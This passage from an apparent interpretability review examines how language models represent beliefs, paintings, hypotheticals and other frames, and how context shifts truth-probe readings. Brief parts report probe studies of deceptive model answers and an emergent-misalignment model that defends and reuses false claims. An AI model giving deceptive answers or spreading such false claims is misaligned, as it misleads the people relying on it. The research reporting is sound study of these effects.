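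Copying the whole activation avoids the problem in this example. It turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the second number at 0, so the answer does not change. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing the effect of copying a learned subspace with the effect of copying the whole activation, for all learned subspaces. The effects of the parts of an activation add up to approximately the effect of the whole. If copying one part moves the answer three times as far as copying everything, the remaining parts must be pushing it back by about two thirds of the distance that the one part moves it.

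Tanyel and Ayvaz compared 18,221 locations across six small models and tasks involving grammar, sentiment and facts. At 16,489 of them, a standard version of DAS moved the output significantly further than copying the whole activation did. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect, usually a small one, where copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead, its effects stayed close to that target, which suggests that most of the excess came from the training objective.

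Steele and colleagues compare their subspaces with random ones but don't report the effect of copying whole activations. That comparison would be easy to add for the value slot but harder for the routers, because copying the anchor's whole activation could also copy its colour. The comparison would be most useful in layers where the model has not yet retrieved a colour for the question.

### Model size, short texts and replication

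The swaps cover models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and short texts built from a few patterns. Each test used 72 to 96 new items per model. Steele and colleagues drew five samples of texts. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered both kinds of question accurately enough on all five, but the two 7-billion-parameter versions did so on only one. Their slot scores were more stable, from 0.81 to 0.92 across the samples.

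The work is a July 2026 preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. A companion preprint extends the results to other frames, but it has the same authors. The belief heads in *Mechanist* are the closest independent evidence, but they don't show whether storage and selection are separate.

### A frame that a probe can read

Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell from the activations at a colour word whether the word belonged to a belief or to reality (its frame). In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 1.000 in every layer from 1 to 28, and near chance with shuffled labels. So the frame can be read at the colour word, even though the slot that controls the answer does not contain it.

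There is no contradiction, because an activation can hold both pieces of information in different directions:

activation at "blue" ≈ colour vector for "blue" + frame vector for "belief" + everything else

The probe reads the frame vector, and the slot covers the colour vector. The swaps show that the model stores believed and real colours in the same form. A researcher with only the probe might have concluded that it stores them separately.

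The model may use the frame vector as an address that helps attention find the right colour, as it uses ordering IDs in a lookback. Or the vector may be an unused leftover of reading "Anna believes". At layer 28, the last in this model, the vector can't affect the answer, because no attention remains to carry anything from the colour word to the question. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* found something similar in image models, where probes could read the number of objects from certain final-layer activations that no longer influenced the model's count. In earlier layers, a researcher could test whether the model uses the vector by swapping the frame vectors of "blue" and "red" and checking whether the answers about Anna and reality also swap.

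A probe can also work on new texts while detecting information the model doesn't use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether settling an earlier gain or loss changes how models bet. In Gemma, the direction that distinguishes settled from unsettled outcomes generalised beyond the prompts used to find it, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices.

Probes are still useful for finding candidate components. When Tiwari and colleagues studied deceptive answers, removing the 16 components with the largest probe weights flipped only 6.1% of answers. Selecting components that were also strongly active in the texts raised this to 17.6%, a difference they could discover only by removing the components.

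The same caution applies to a probe trained to separate Anna's beliefs from reality and then tested on the sentence about the note. If the probe classified the note's "green" with Anna's "blue", it might only be detecting that both sentences attribute a claim to someone or something.

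## From beliefs to paintings, films and reported speech

Sentences can introduce frames other than beliefs, such as paintings, past states and hypotheticals. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues tested whether a subspace that controls answers about beliefs also controls answers about these other frames. Their texts contain no notes, signs or files, but a painting, like a document, has content without having a mind, and reported speech has the same grammar as "the note says". These similarities make their preprint the closest evidence so far on whether a mechanism for beliefs extends to documents.

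### Fauconnier's theory and its rival

According to Fauconnier, a French linguist, listeners build small partial models of a situation, or *mental spaces*, as they interpret speech. The *base space* contains what the speakers take to be real. Expressions such as "Anna believes", "in the painting" and "if" are *space builders*, which open another space where the cup can have a different colour. *Connectors* link the cup in one space to its counterparts in the others. Under his *Access Principle*, a speaker can refer to an object in one space by describing its counterpart in another. "In the painting, the red cup is green" therefore makes sense, because "red" describes the real cup and "green" the painted one. In this theory, beliefs need no rules of their own. *Mental Spaces*, another of Steele's short online notes, includes "according to" among the space builders, so "according to the note"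 would open a space just as "Anna believes" does.

Formal semantics, which uses logic to analyse meaning, distinguishes these expressions. The truth of a hypothetical depends on other possible worlds, while the truth of a past-tense sentence depends on an earlier time. Belief reports are stricter about substituting equivalent terms. Anna can believe that there are 12 cups on the shelf without believing that the number of cups is the square root of 144, although 12 equals the square root of 144 in every possible world. Many semanticists therefore treat belief as a distinct case.

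The two theories concern the meaning of English sentences, and a model could store the colours for every frame in the same way while drawing different inferences from each. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test substitution. Their results therefore suggest which theory the model's internal organisation resembles more, but they can't show which theory is right about English.

### Nine frames and what probes recover

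A typical text gives a cup's real colour, such as blue, and its colour in a painting, such as green, in two sentences that appear in random order. A final sentence, "Consider the cup", does not specify a frame. With four possible colours, guessing gives 25% accuracy. Steele and colleagues replaced the painting with eight other frames, which they sorted into four classes. The wording of some examples below is illustrative.

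| Class | Frame | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude reports | Belief | Anna believes the cup is green |
| Attitude reports | Reported speech | Anna said the cup was green |
| Possibilities | Hypothetical | If things were different, the cup would be green |
| Possibilities | Modal | Possibly, the cup is green |
| Time | Past | In the past, the cup was green |
| Time | Yesterday | Yesterday, the cup was green |
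| Fiction and pictures | Painting | In the painting, the cup is green |
| Fiction and pictures | Film | In the movie, the cup is green |
| Fiction and pictures | Dream | In the dream, the cup is green |

In Qwen2.5-3B, linear probes at the final "cup" recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the colour in the painting with 94%. Accuracy for the second colour ranged from 89% to 95% across the nine frames. When Steele and colleagues varied the wording within each frame, it fell to 69–84%, still far above chance.

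However, the probes may mostly detect which colours a text has mentioned. In another test, the text also described a bowl, with its own real and painted colours. A probe at "cup" recovered the cup's colours only seven percentage points better than the bowl's in Qwen2.5-3B and nine points better in Pythia-2.8b, and the difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. A probe would probably recover the colour on a note just as easily, which would tell us little about how the model connects that colour to the note.

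Probes for the frame itself are more informative. A direction that separated "in the painting" from "in reality" at the word "cup" also classified the bowl correctly in 88% to 100% of cases. Steele and colleagues then used texts that described properties such as hair, wealth and size, with no colours. A direction that separated reality from a film for one property also did so for another, with accuracies of 83% in Qwen2.5-3B and 89% in Pythia-2.8b. The models therefore represent something about the frame that does not depend on the object or its colour.

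The frames also share some of this information. Steele and colleagues compared ten directions, one for each of the nine frames and one for the contrast between an actor's real life and a role. Together, the directions took up four or five dimensions. They would have taken up about ten if the frames had nothing in common, and one if a single direction served them all. One shared component accounted for about 40% of the variation.

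### Hand-built and learned directions

Steering Qwen2.5-3B along the difference between its average activations for paintings and for reality had no more effect on which colour the model gave than steering it along random directions. Steele and colleagues therefore also tried swapping activations between texts, along either this direction or a subspace learned with DAS.

| Subspace swapped in Qwen2.5-3B | Answers that changed to the painting's colour |
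|---|---|
| One random dimension | 58.3% |
| One hand-built dimension | 58.3% |
| One learned dimension | 88.3% |
| Two learned dimensions | 96.7% |
| Four learned dimensions | 100% |

The exact tie between the first two rows is a coincidence of that run, but the averages over three runs were also close, at 56% for random dimensions and 59% for hand-built ones. One learned dimension averaged 96%. In Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, one learned dimension changed every answer, compared with baselines of 58% and 70%.

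A likely reason is that the two methods pick out different things. The hand-built direction captures whatever distinguishes paintings from reality on average, whether or not later layers use it. Because the colours vary at random, averaging also removes most of the information about individual colours. DAS searches directly for dimensions that change the answer, and these could encode the frame, the colour or both.

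The choice of method also affects whether frames appear to share a mechanism. When Steele and colleagues steered a model along hand-built directions, a frame's own direction raised the share of changed answers by 39 percentage points over a random control, while another frame's direction raised it by only seven. Neither margin is reliable, because both come from comparisons with a single random direction, and three random directions tested in the same way changed anywhere from 2% to 57% of answers. The gap between the margins would otherwise suggest that each frame has its own mechanism. The evidence for a shared mechanism therefore comes from the learned subspaces.

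### Transfer between frames

For the main test, Steele and colleagues used DAS to find an eight-dimensional subspace that controlled answers in one frame, then applied it unchanged to the others. For example, they tested whether a subspace trained on "If things were different, the flower would be white" also changed the answer about what Alice believes or what colour the flower was yesterday. The subspaces changed every answer in their own frame. The table gives their transfer scores, averaged over three runs, and the share of answers they changed in other frames.

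| Model | Average transfer score | Lowest and highest score | Answers changed in other frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 | 81–85% |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 | 92% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 | 79–84% |

All three averages exceed the threshold of 0.7 that Steele and colleagues set in advance, but Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B each had a run below it, so the evidence that these two models pass is weak. The evidence for some sharing is much stronger, because every run was far above the random floor.

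The shared part also seems small. Four-dimensional subspaces scored 0.79, 0.82 and 0.71 in the three models, within 0.06 of the eight-dimensional ones. The shared part extends to the future, a frame outside the original set. A subspace trained on the past changed 81% to 90% of answers about the future, compared with 27% to 33% for random subspaces.

These transfer tests covered five kinds of frame: belief, painting, hypothetical, modal and temporal. They did not include reported speech, films or dreams, which appear in the probe results. Steele and colleagues describe the router in their project overview as shared across kinds of frame, but they have not shown that a subspace trained on Anna's belief controls answers about what Ben said, let alone about what is written in a note.

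In all three models, subspaces trained on paintings controlled the other frames less well than subspaces trained on any other frame. This matters for documents because the painting is the only one of the five frames that concerns the content of a physical object. Subspaces trained on notes might transfer better, since a note about a cup usually makes a claim about the real cup and a painting of one does not. But the hypothetical makes no claim about the real cup either, and subspaces trained on it transferred better than those trained on paintings, so this difference can't fully explain the paintings' weaker results.

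### A shared router or a shared word?

These scores could be high even if the frames had separate routers, because a subspace that only encodes the next word also transfers well. DAS may have found such subspaces, since it searches for ones that make the model output the colour from the source text.

The location of the swaps makes this a serious possibility. To find where the model prepares its answer, Steele and colleagues measured how much each attention head contributes directly to the score of each colour word. A few heads in late layers did most of this work, and the swaps were at different positions relative to them:

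| Model | Number of layers | Layers with the main output-writing heads | Layer of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 31–33 | 34 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 32 | 16–20 | 19 |
| Falcon3-3B | 22 | 19–21 | 13 |

Steele and colleagues say the swaps take place at or before the layers that write the output. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, layer 34 comes after these layers, so the activations may already contain the word the model is about to produce. The clearest evidence for a shared mechanism before that stage comes from Falcon3-3B, which also has the lowest score.

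Pythia-2.8b's high score is suspicious for another reason. When a text gave two objects different colours in reality and in a painting, Pythia answered only 45% of questions correctly, compared with 85% for Qwen2.5-3B. In a test with up to four frames for one object, Pythia did no better than guessing. The model that is worst at selecting a frame seems unlikely to have the most general mechanism for doing so. A subspace that carries the colour word would explain the high score more easily.

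A control experiment supports the existence of a router for paintings. As in their tests of the belief router, Steele and colleagues took activations from a text with a different colour, this time about a painting. The model mostly switched to the painting's colour in the text being tested, and gave the colour from the other text in at most 13% of cases. This held in the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5.

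But they report this control for paintings, not for transfer between frames. The missing experiment would train a subspace on beliefs, then apply it to a question about a painting, using a source with a different colour. They also argue that the frame direction can't be a colour direction because it works for properties such as hair and wealth. This argument is about a direction that probes found, which may differ from the subspaces that DAS learned.

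### Heads that write the answer

The output-writing heads differ between frames, which is evidence against a mechanism that is the same for all frames from beginning to end. In each model, the eight heads that contributed most to the painting's colour did not overlap at all with the eight that contributed most to the real colour, as Steele and colleagues note on their project page. The heads for different non-actual frames overlapped only partially, and the pattern varied between models.

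The zero overlap between the painting heads and the reality heads may partly reflect how the heads were ranked. Steele and colleagues plot the difference between a head's contribution to the painting's colour and its contribution to the real one. If they also ranked the heads by this difference, no head could be near the top of both lists, even if it contributed strongly to both colours. Ranking the two contributions separately would avoid this.

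The partial overlap between beliefs, paintings and other frames is more relevant to notes, because it suggests that the frames could share a router but use different heads to deliver the selected colour. If so, switching off the heads that write Anna's colour could leave answers about the note intact, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that beliefs and notes share nothing earlier in the network.

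### The limits of three-billion-parameter models

The three models in the transfer tests are the same three small models that failed a test of beliefs derived from what a character saw. In their work on belief and reality, Steele and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b favoured the most recent colour, while Falcon3-3B was unreliable in a less systematic way. Qwen2.5-3B also relied on order at first, but with four worked examples its accuracy was 87% whichever painter the character had seen. So at least one of the models can derive such beliefs when the prompt includes worked examples.

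The transfer tests used beliefs that the text stated, so this failure does not invalidate them, but they provide no evidence about derived beliefs, which are common in stories and may require more machinery to track than the contents of notes do. The results for larger models come from different tests, mostly of the value slot or of frames inside other frames. Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of transfers between simple frames in a model that handles both stated and derived beliefs well.

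### The evidence nearest to documents

Reported speech is grammatically closest to "the note says". When Steele and colleagues trained a probe to recognise one frame and tested it on another, accuracy was 89% to 92% for frames of the same class and 53% to 76% for frames of different classes. Belief and reported speech together form one class, so a model seems to represent "Anna believes" and "Anna said" in similar ways. Belief was also no further from the hypothetical than is typical for frames of different classes, whereas one might expect a greater distance if models treated belief as a special case.

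This similarity could extend to notes if it reflects the attribution of a claim to a source. But both frames in this class usually have a person as their subject, so the similarity could equally reflect the presence of a person. With only two frames, the results can't separate these explanations. Testing "the note says" would separate them, because it attributes a claim to something that isn't a person.

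The wording "according to", which is common with documents, provides a second link. A painting router trained on "in the painting" also worked when the text used "shows", "depicts" or "according to". In Qwen2.5-3B, it changed between 98% and 100% of answers to the painting's colour, and no answer gave the colour from the source text. All these phrasings referred to a painting, however, so the result does not show that the router would work for "according to the note".

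A third link comes from derived values, which the model has to infer. Steele and colleagues compared stated and derived colours in Qwen2.5-14B, for both beliefs and paintings. A derived painting colour depends on which of several possible subjects the painting shows. They trained subspaces at the colour word, and one trained on derived beliefs controlled answers about derived painting colours almost completely, with a score of 0.996.

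That score looks less remarkable next to the others from the same experiment. Subspaces trained on stated colours scored 0.77 on stated colours in the other frame and 0.75 on derived ones. High scores are normal at the colour word, where the value slot holds colours from different frames in much the same form. The additional transfer between derived colours is more interesting. The model can infer a colour in a painting without anyone in the painting seeing anything, so whatever the two kinds of inference share can't be specific to seeing.

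The shared component might instead reflect the structure of the texts. A text that states a belief can involve just one colour, whereas deriving a belief requires the model to choose between several, and the shared component could encode that choice. Either way, the result suggests a prediction about the card on which a clerk copied the cup's colour on Monday. A subspace trained on Anna's derived beliefs should control answers about the card at least as well as one trained on her stated beliefs. The evidence for this prediction comes from a single model.

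Steele has also released *Mental Spaces Corpus* (2026), a set of texts for further experiments. The texts are about beliefs, paintings, dreams, films, stories and hypotheticals, and some place one frame inside another. Each item gives a different colour for each competing frame, presents its sentences in random order and lists the shortcuts it guards against. Some items describe two objects, so that a model can't succeed merely by recognising that the text mentions a painting.

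The corpus is not the exact data behind the published results, and its documentation doesn't mention notes, signs or files, but these should be easy to add. The sentence "In the story, the hat is red" already attributes a colour to a text, although readers don't expect a story to be accurate. Replacing "in the story" with "according to the label" would give a matched item about a document that is meant to describe the real hat.

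### Reporting a colour and using it

Another experiment suggests that controlling what a model reports may not control what it infers. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the recipient.

| Trained subspace | Reported colours changed | Recipients changed |
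|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Recipient | 32% | 100% |

The model therefore seems to use partly separate information to report a colour and to apply the rule. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed 49% of recipients. Pythia-2.8b could not apply the rule, so the test was uninformative for that model.

This limits what a transfer test between Anna and a note can establish. Suppose intervening on a subspace changes the model's answer about the note from green to red. The model might still send the cup to Anna, as if the note said green. It would then have a shared mechanism for reporting the colours attributed to Anna and the note, but a separate mechanism for acting on them that the intervention didn't affect. The experiment used only one rule about colours, so it's unclear how far other inferences are also separate from reporting.

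### Frames inside other frames

A sentence can also place one frame inside another, as in "Anna used to believe the cup was blue", which puts a belief in the past. Capable models generally answered questions about such combinations almost perfectly, including questions about what a character once said, except when the combination involved possibility. When a text stated what Anna believed and then what she *might* believe, the models often answered both questions with the colour from her actual belief.

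Steele and colleagues looked for the value slot and routers in four combinations, using models with at least seven billion parameters. The table compares each combination with the simpler frame it builds on.

| Combination | Transfer at the colour word | Transfer between routers, in the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| A belief in the past | 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| A painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
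| A photograph of a painting | 0.885 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| A painting inside a belief | 0.968 | 0.00 / 0.02 |

The combinations use the same value slot but have their own routers. This held in three model families for the painting inside a belief. The pattern also appeared in the two combinations that don't involve beliefs, so it is not specific to representing minds.

This seems to contradict the high transfer between simple frames, since a subspace trained on hypotheticals works for beliefs but one trained on a present belief doesn't work for a past belief. Steele and colleagues suggest an explanation for a similar contrast between paintings and reality. Their transfer tests concern the choice of a non-actual frame over reality, and different non-actual frames could share the machinery for that choice while reality has a separate router. They leave open whether two simple non-actual frames,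 such as a belief and a painting, also have separate routers.

The combinations suggest that separate routers are possible when a text contains two competing non-actual frames. But the search may make this result more likely, because DAS has to distinguish a past belief from a present one to find a router for it, and the easiest solution may be a subspace that encodes only the difference between past and present. Steele and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They conclude only that a distinct router exists and make no claim about how the model builds it from the routers for belief and past.

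The same issue arises in the original text, where Anna believes the cup is blue, the note says it is green, and it is really red. The texts in the transfer tests contain only one non-actual colour, so a subspace that means "not reality" is enough to select it. In the original text, that subspace would leave both blue and green as possible answers. A researcher could test this by applying a router trained on Anna's beliefs to the question about the cup's real colour. If the answer always becomes blue, the router selects Anna's belief. If it becomes blue in some texts and green in others, the router may only move the model away from reality, in which case the model must use something else to distinguish Anna's belief from the note.

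## When a text changes what the model itself treats as true

A model can correctly report that Anna believes the cup is blue without treating her belief as true. Most of the experiments on characters and paintings tested only such reports. It is harder to measure whether a text changes what the model itself treats as true. Researchers have used probes, ordinary questions about the world, and tests of whether a model will defend a claim, and these methods don't always give the same result.

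### Premises that move a truth probe

A *truth direction* is a direction in activation space that separates a model's activations for true statements from those for false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this separation for simple statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. A probe for this direction outputs a score between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before each statement and measured how the probe's reading changed. For example, the premise "December is during the winter for New York" came before the statement that days in New York are shortest in December. They labeled the premise either correct or incorrect in the prompt.

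They used material from school science questions, whose answers a model may already have learned, and descriptions of pictures that were not given to the model. For the descriptions, the text was the model's only source of information, as it is for the colour of Anna's cup. The table gives average readings for Llama-2-7B from a probe trained on statements without premises. With no premise in the prompt, the average was about 0.5 for both kinds of material.

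| Statement | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Science, follows from the premise | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Science, contradicts the premise | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Picture, follows from the premise | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Picture, contradicts the premise | 0.38 | 0.35 |

When the prompt called a premise correct, the probe's readings moved in the right direction, even though the probe had never seen a premise in training. So the truth direction encodes more than facts the model learned earlier. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by the premises.

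The readings for rejected premises are more worrying. If the model relies on the text, its reading for a statement should fall when the text rejects a supporting premise. If it relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, the reading should stay the same whichever label the text uses. The science readings lie between these two patterns, but the picture readings fit neither. When the prompt said that "Four children are playing in some water" was an incorrect description, a statement such as "The children are wet" tended to get a higher reading than with no premise.

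The picture statements are known to be flawed because their wording alone often gives away whether they are true, and the probe may partly track that pattern. But a probe trained with premises in the prompt behaved similarly. Its average reading for statements that followed from a premise was 0.50 with no premise in the prompt, 0.92 when the prompt called the premise correct, and 0.77 when the prompt called it incorrect. So a note that the text describes as wrong might still move a model somewhat towards treating its content as true.

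Irrelevant text also moved the readings. In the science material, random characters in place of the premise moved them 68% as far, on average, as the real premise did, and an unrelated sentence moved them 79% as far. For the pictures, the figures were 91% and 106%. Probes trained with premises were affected less, at 46% to 61%.

Schouten and colleagues found this sensitivity with several probing methods, and models' answers show a similar weakness, so the fault is less likely to lie in the probes. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which evidence arrives over several turns and the model has to list the rules or circuit faults that remain possible. Qwen3.5-9B often solved a puzzle presented alone but failed the same puzzle when the prompt also contained irrelevant text. This happened at least once in three attempts for 84% of the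 rule puzzles and 95% of the circuit puzzles.

Later work on truth directions gives somewhat better evidence on the effect of relevance. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the directions with and without added text in four models. The two were nearly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. In the final layer, the only one where they compared relevant and random text, relevant text changed the direction more in most cases. The picture statements show that a larger change is not necessarily a correct one.

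Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that asking a model to evaluate correctness significantly changed the geometry of the truth direction and how well probes generalised. Truth directions also emerged in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning tasks. A researcher who applies an ordinary truth probe to "the cup is green" after a paragraph about a note could therefore get a misleading reading just because of the layer or the instructions.

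Surrounding text may have so much influence because of how models learn to represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones. A truth direction emerged because it helped the model predict what came next. If large models learn truth directions in this way, such a direction may partly encode how reliable the surrounding text is, and a false sentence could then lower an unrelated sentence's reading along it.

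### Does the truth of a premise affect what follows?

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the truth direction plays a part in this by moving the premise's activations towards "false" along that direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, without changing the text. They then measured the probe's output at the later statement.

Readings fell for statements that followed from the premise and rose for statements that contradicted it, by at most about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use the position of one sentence along the truth direction when it computes the position of the next. In the cup example, a text that led a model to place "the cup is green" nearer to "true" could also affect where it places a later sentence such as "the cup is the same colour as grass".

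However, none of these premises is attributed to a source. The prompt labels each premise correct or incorrect, whereas "the note says the cup is green" doesn't indicate whether the claim is correct. The experiment examines how a model goes from accepting one claim to accepting another, but not how it comes to accept a claim attributed to a source.

Instruction tuning may affect that earlier step. The later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B responded much more strongly than those of the base version to whether the prompt affirmed or rejected a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. This would make sense for a model that has to follow a user's instructions, but it could also lead the model to believe files too readily.

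### A direction that selects the text or the model's memory

Another way to study acceptance is to give a model a text that contradicts what it learned in training and ask it a question about the world. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds an instruction to either use only the text or ignore it. For example, if the text states that the capital of France is London and the question is "What is the capital of France?", the right answer is "London" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly.

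Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task. To find where the model processes the instruction, they took the outputs of its attention layers at the last token of one prompt and copied them into a prompt with the opposite instruction. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, but the answer from the text remained improbable until after layer 24. The model apparently selects a source first and retrieves the answer later. The routers and lookbacks for characters' beliefs work in a similar order.

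At layer 16, they learned a single direction *u* that controls the selection. Their intervention removes the activation's current position along *u* and sets a new one:

h_new = h − (u · h)u + c u

They removed the instruction from the prompt and set *c* by hand, to 6 for the text and −6 for memory. The model then reached 83% accuracy on pairs, compared with 95% when it read the instruction. Because *c* is the same for every question, it cannot carry "London" or "Paris" over from another prompt, whereas some of the subspaces for paintings and beliefs might have carried colours over.

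The same direction also worked in the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had not been fine-tuned on the task. Accuracy there reached 73% without worked examples, far above the accuracy with written instructions. In the base model, the direction worked well when the prompt included ten examples, failed completely without them, and had relatively little effect after fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which also worked in other versions of the same model. Each family has its own direction, so the three appear to share only the general mechanism.

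Models that were better at the task also separated the two instructions more clearly along the direction (correlation 0.91). This suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model to use an existing selection mechanism rather than building a new one.

It is less clear that the direction controls *acceptance*. An instruction to answer only from the text arguably changes the question from "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of France according to this text?" A model could answer "London" to the second question without accepting the text's claim. In that case, the direction would be a router between the text and the model's memory, much like the routers between Anna's belief and reality. The intervention also works without a written instruction, but this doesn't rule out the router explanation, because intervening may have the same effect as adding the instruction.

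The direction also chooses only between the text as a whole and the model's memory. It can't distinguish blue, green and red in the original cup example, because the text supplies all three colours and the model has no memory of the cup. The direction would matter more if a file said that the capital of France is London. Setting it to memory should then restore "Paris" as the answer to "What is the capital of France?" If this also changed the answer to "What does the file say?" from London to Paris, the direction would control the use of the text in general, including reports of what it says.

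Models were better at following the text when it stated the answer outright. In some arithmetic problems, the text only redefined part of the expression, for example by saying that 5 = 9, and the model had to work out that (5 + 1)/2 then equals 5 instead of 3. Only drawing conclusions like this from the text, rather than copying an answer, would show that the model treats the text as a description of the world.

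### Speaking as Darwin

Role-play more clearly separates what a model asserts from what it accepts as true. A model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 may assert that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, as many scientists believed at the time. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, whether playing such a role also changes the readings from truth probes.

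They compared two kinds of false statement for each of 15 historical roles. *Era-believed* statements are ones the person would probably have accepted, like the one about the aether. *Era-false* statements are on similar topics, but the person would have rejected them. This comparison separates the effect of the role from the effect of falsehood.

A prompt describing the role made the model identify as the character in every test, but it lowered the probe's scores for all kinds of statement at one of the main layers. The average fell by 1.88 for era-false statements, 0.91 for era-believed ones and 2.38 for simple truths. Scores for the character's beliefs fell least, but the role did not make the probe score them as true.

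Some of this protection is not specific to the character. When the prompt contained 32 biographical facts about the character instead of a description, era-believed statements gained 0.88 relative to era-false ones. The gain was 0.67 with facts about *other* historical people and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. Much of the apparent effect of Darwin's beliefs in the larger model could therefore come from a general historical setting. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person had a positive effect.

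Sturgeon and colleagues also compared three ways of training the model. They scaled the probe's readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how far the readings for false claims rose. They also challenged the model on false claims it had just made ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims.

| Training | Rise in truth reading | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
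|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a model on a written account of a character's worldview and on the model's own descriptions of itself in that role. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice. The last row is only roughly comparable with the others because it uses different false claims and its truth reading covers only the claims about historical atrocities.

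Simple role-play is shallow by both measures, but the order of character training and emergent misalignment depends on the measure. Character training made the model defend claims more often than emergent misalignment did, but it moved the probe less than half as far. For individual statements in the first row, the two measures were only weakly related. The model defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those with scores one standard deviation above.

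Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. The probe's direction, which encodes something like endorsement by the character's era, was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so moving along one barely changes the position along the other. The model can therefore represent "people in Darwin's time accepted this" separately from "this is true". A model that did the same for documents could represent "the file states P" without moving P towards "true".

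The small cosine is weaker evidence that the two directions are separate than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The statements used to find the endorsement direction were also all false, so their truth could not help the probe tell them apart. Directions that are perpendicular in one layer can still interact in later ones. Role-play hardly raised the truth readings, which is better evidence for the separation than the angle.

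### When a claim's falsehood changes the report of a belief

Conversely, what a model treats as true can affect what it reports about someone's belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes. Half of the 1,000 claims were false. The researchers also tried 17 other expressions in place of "believe".

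With "believe", accuracy was on average 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The difference grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The difference stayed large for the group of expressions that includes "I was told" and "I read online", which concern where a claim came from. The problem therefore doesn't seem limited to the word "believe" and may extend to questions about what a document says.

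The models often checked the claim when the prompt asked only about the user. For example, when a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B pointed out the historical errors and answered "no". Nguyen and Salim used another model to classify 9,000 responses and found fact-checking in 43% of them. On false claims, responses that fact-checked the claim were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

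To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, they added an instruction to the prompt. With expressions such as "believe" and "think", accuracy on false claims changed as follows:

| Instruction about fact-checking | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Required | 37.2% |
| Permitted | 56.8% |
| Forbidden | 80.7% |

The models can therefore usually report a false belief when the task is clear. Fact-checking is probably not the whole explanation, because an instruction that merely permitted it also helped. All three instructions include the phrase "the user's stated belief", which may have clarified what the question was about.

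Newer models still have this problem, and a model's size doesn't predict it well. In a check on whether the order of the answer options mattered, Gemma 3 27B was right about 97% of false claims when "Yes" came first, while the newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B was right about only 33%. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models.

In nine of the ten models, the last token of the prompt attended significantly more to the claim when the model went on to answer wrongly. Nguyen and Salim then reduced this attention while the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted 2 from the attention score of every token in the claim, which multiplies its weight relative to other tokens by e⁻², or about 0.14. Accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. Accuracy at recognising the same kind of claim as false fell only from 83% to 80%, so the intervention didn't simply make the model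 say yes. But the intervention had little effect in most of the other models, so attention to the claim is at best part of the cause of the wrong answers.

These errors limit what the experiments with coloured cups can show. A model has no prior knowledge of Anna's cup, so "Anna believes the cup is blue" never conflicts with what it learned in training. If Anna believed that the Holy Land was under Buddhist rule, the model's fact-checking could interfere with its report of her belief, even if it stored that belief correctly. A subspace that transfers perfectly from Anna's belief to a note about a cup might therefore work less well for a note that contains a well-known falsehood.

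### From "the file says P" to "P"

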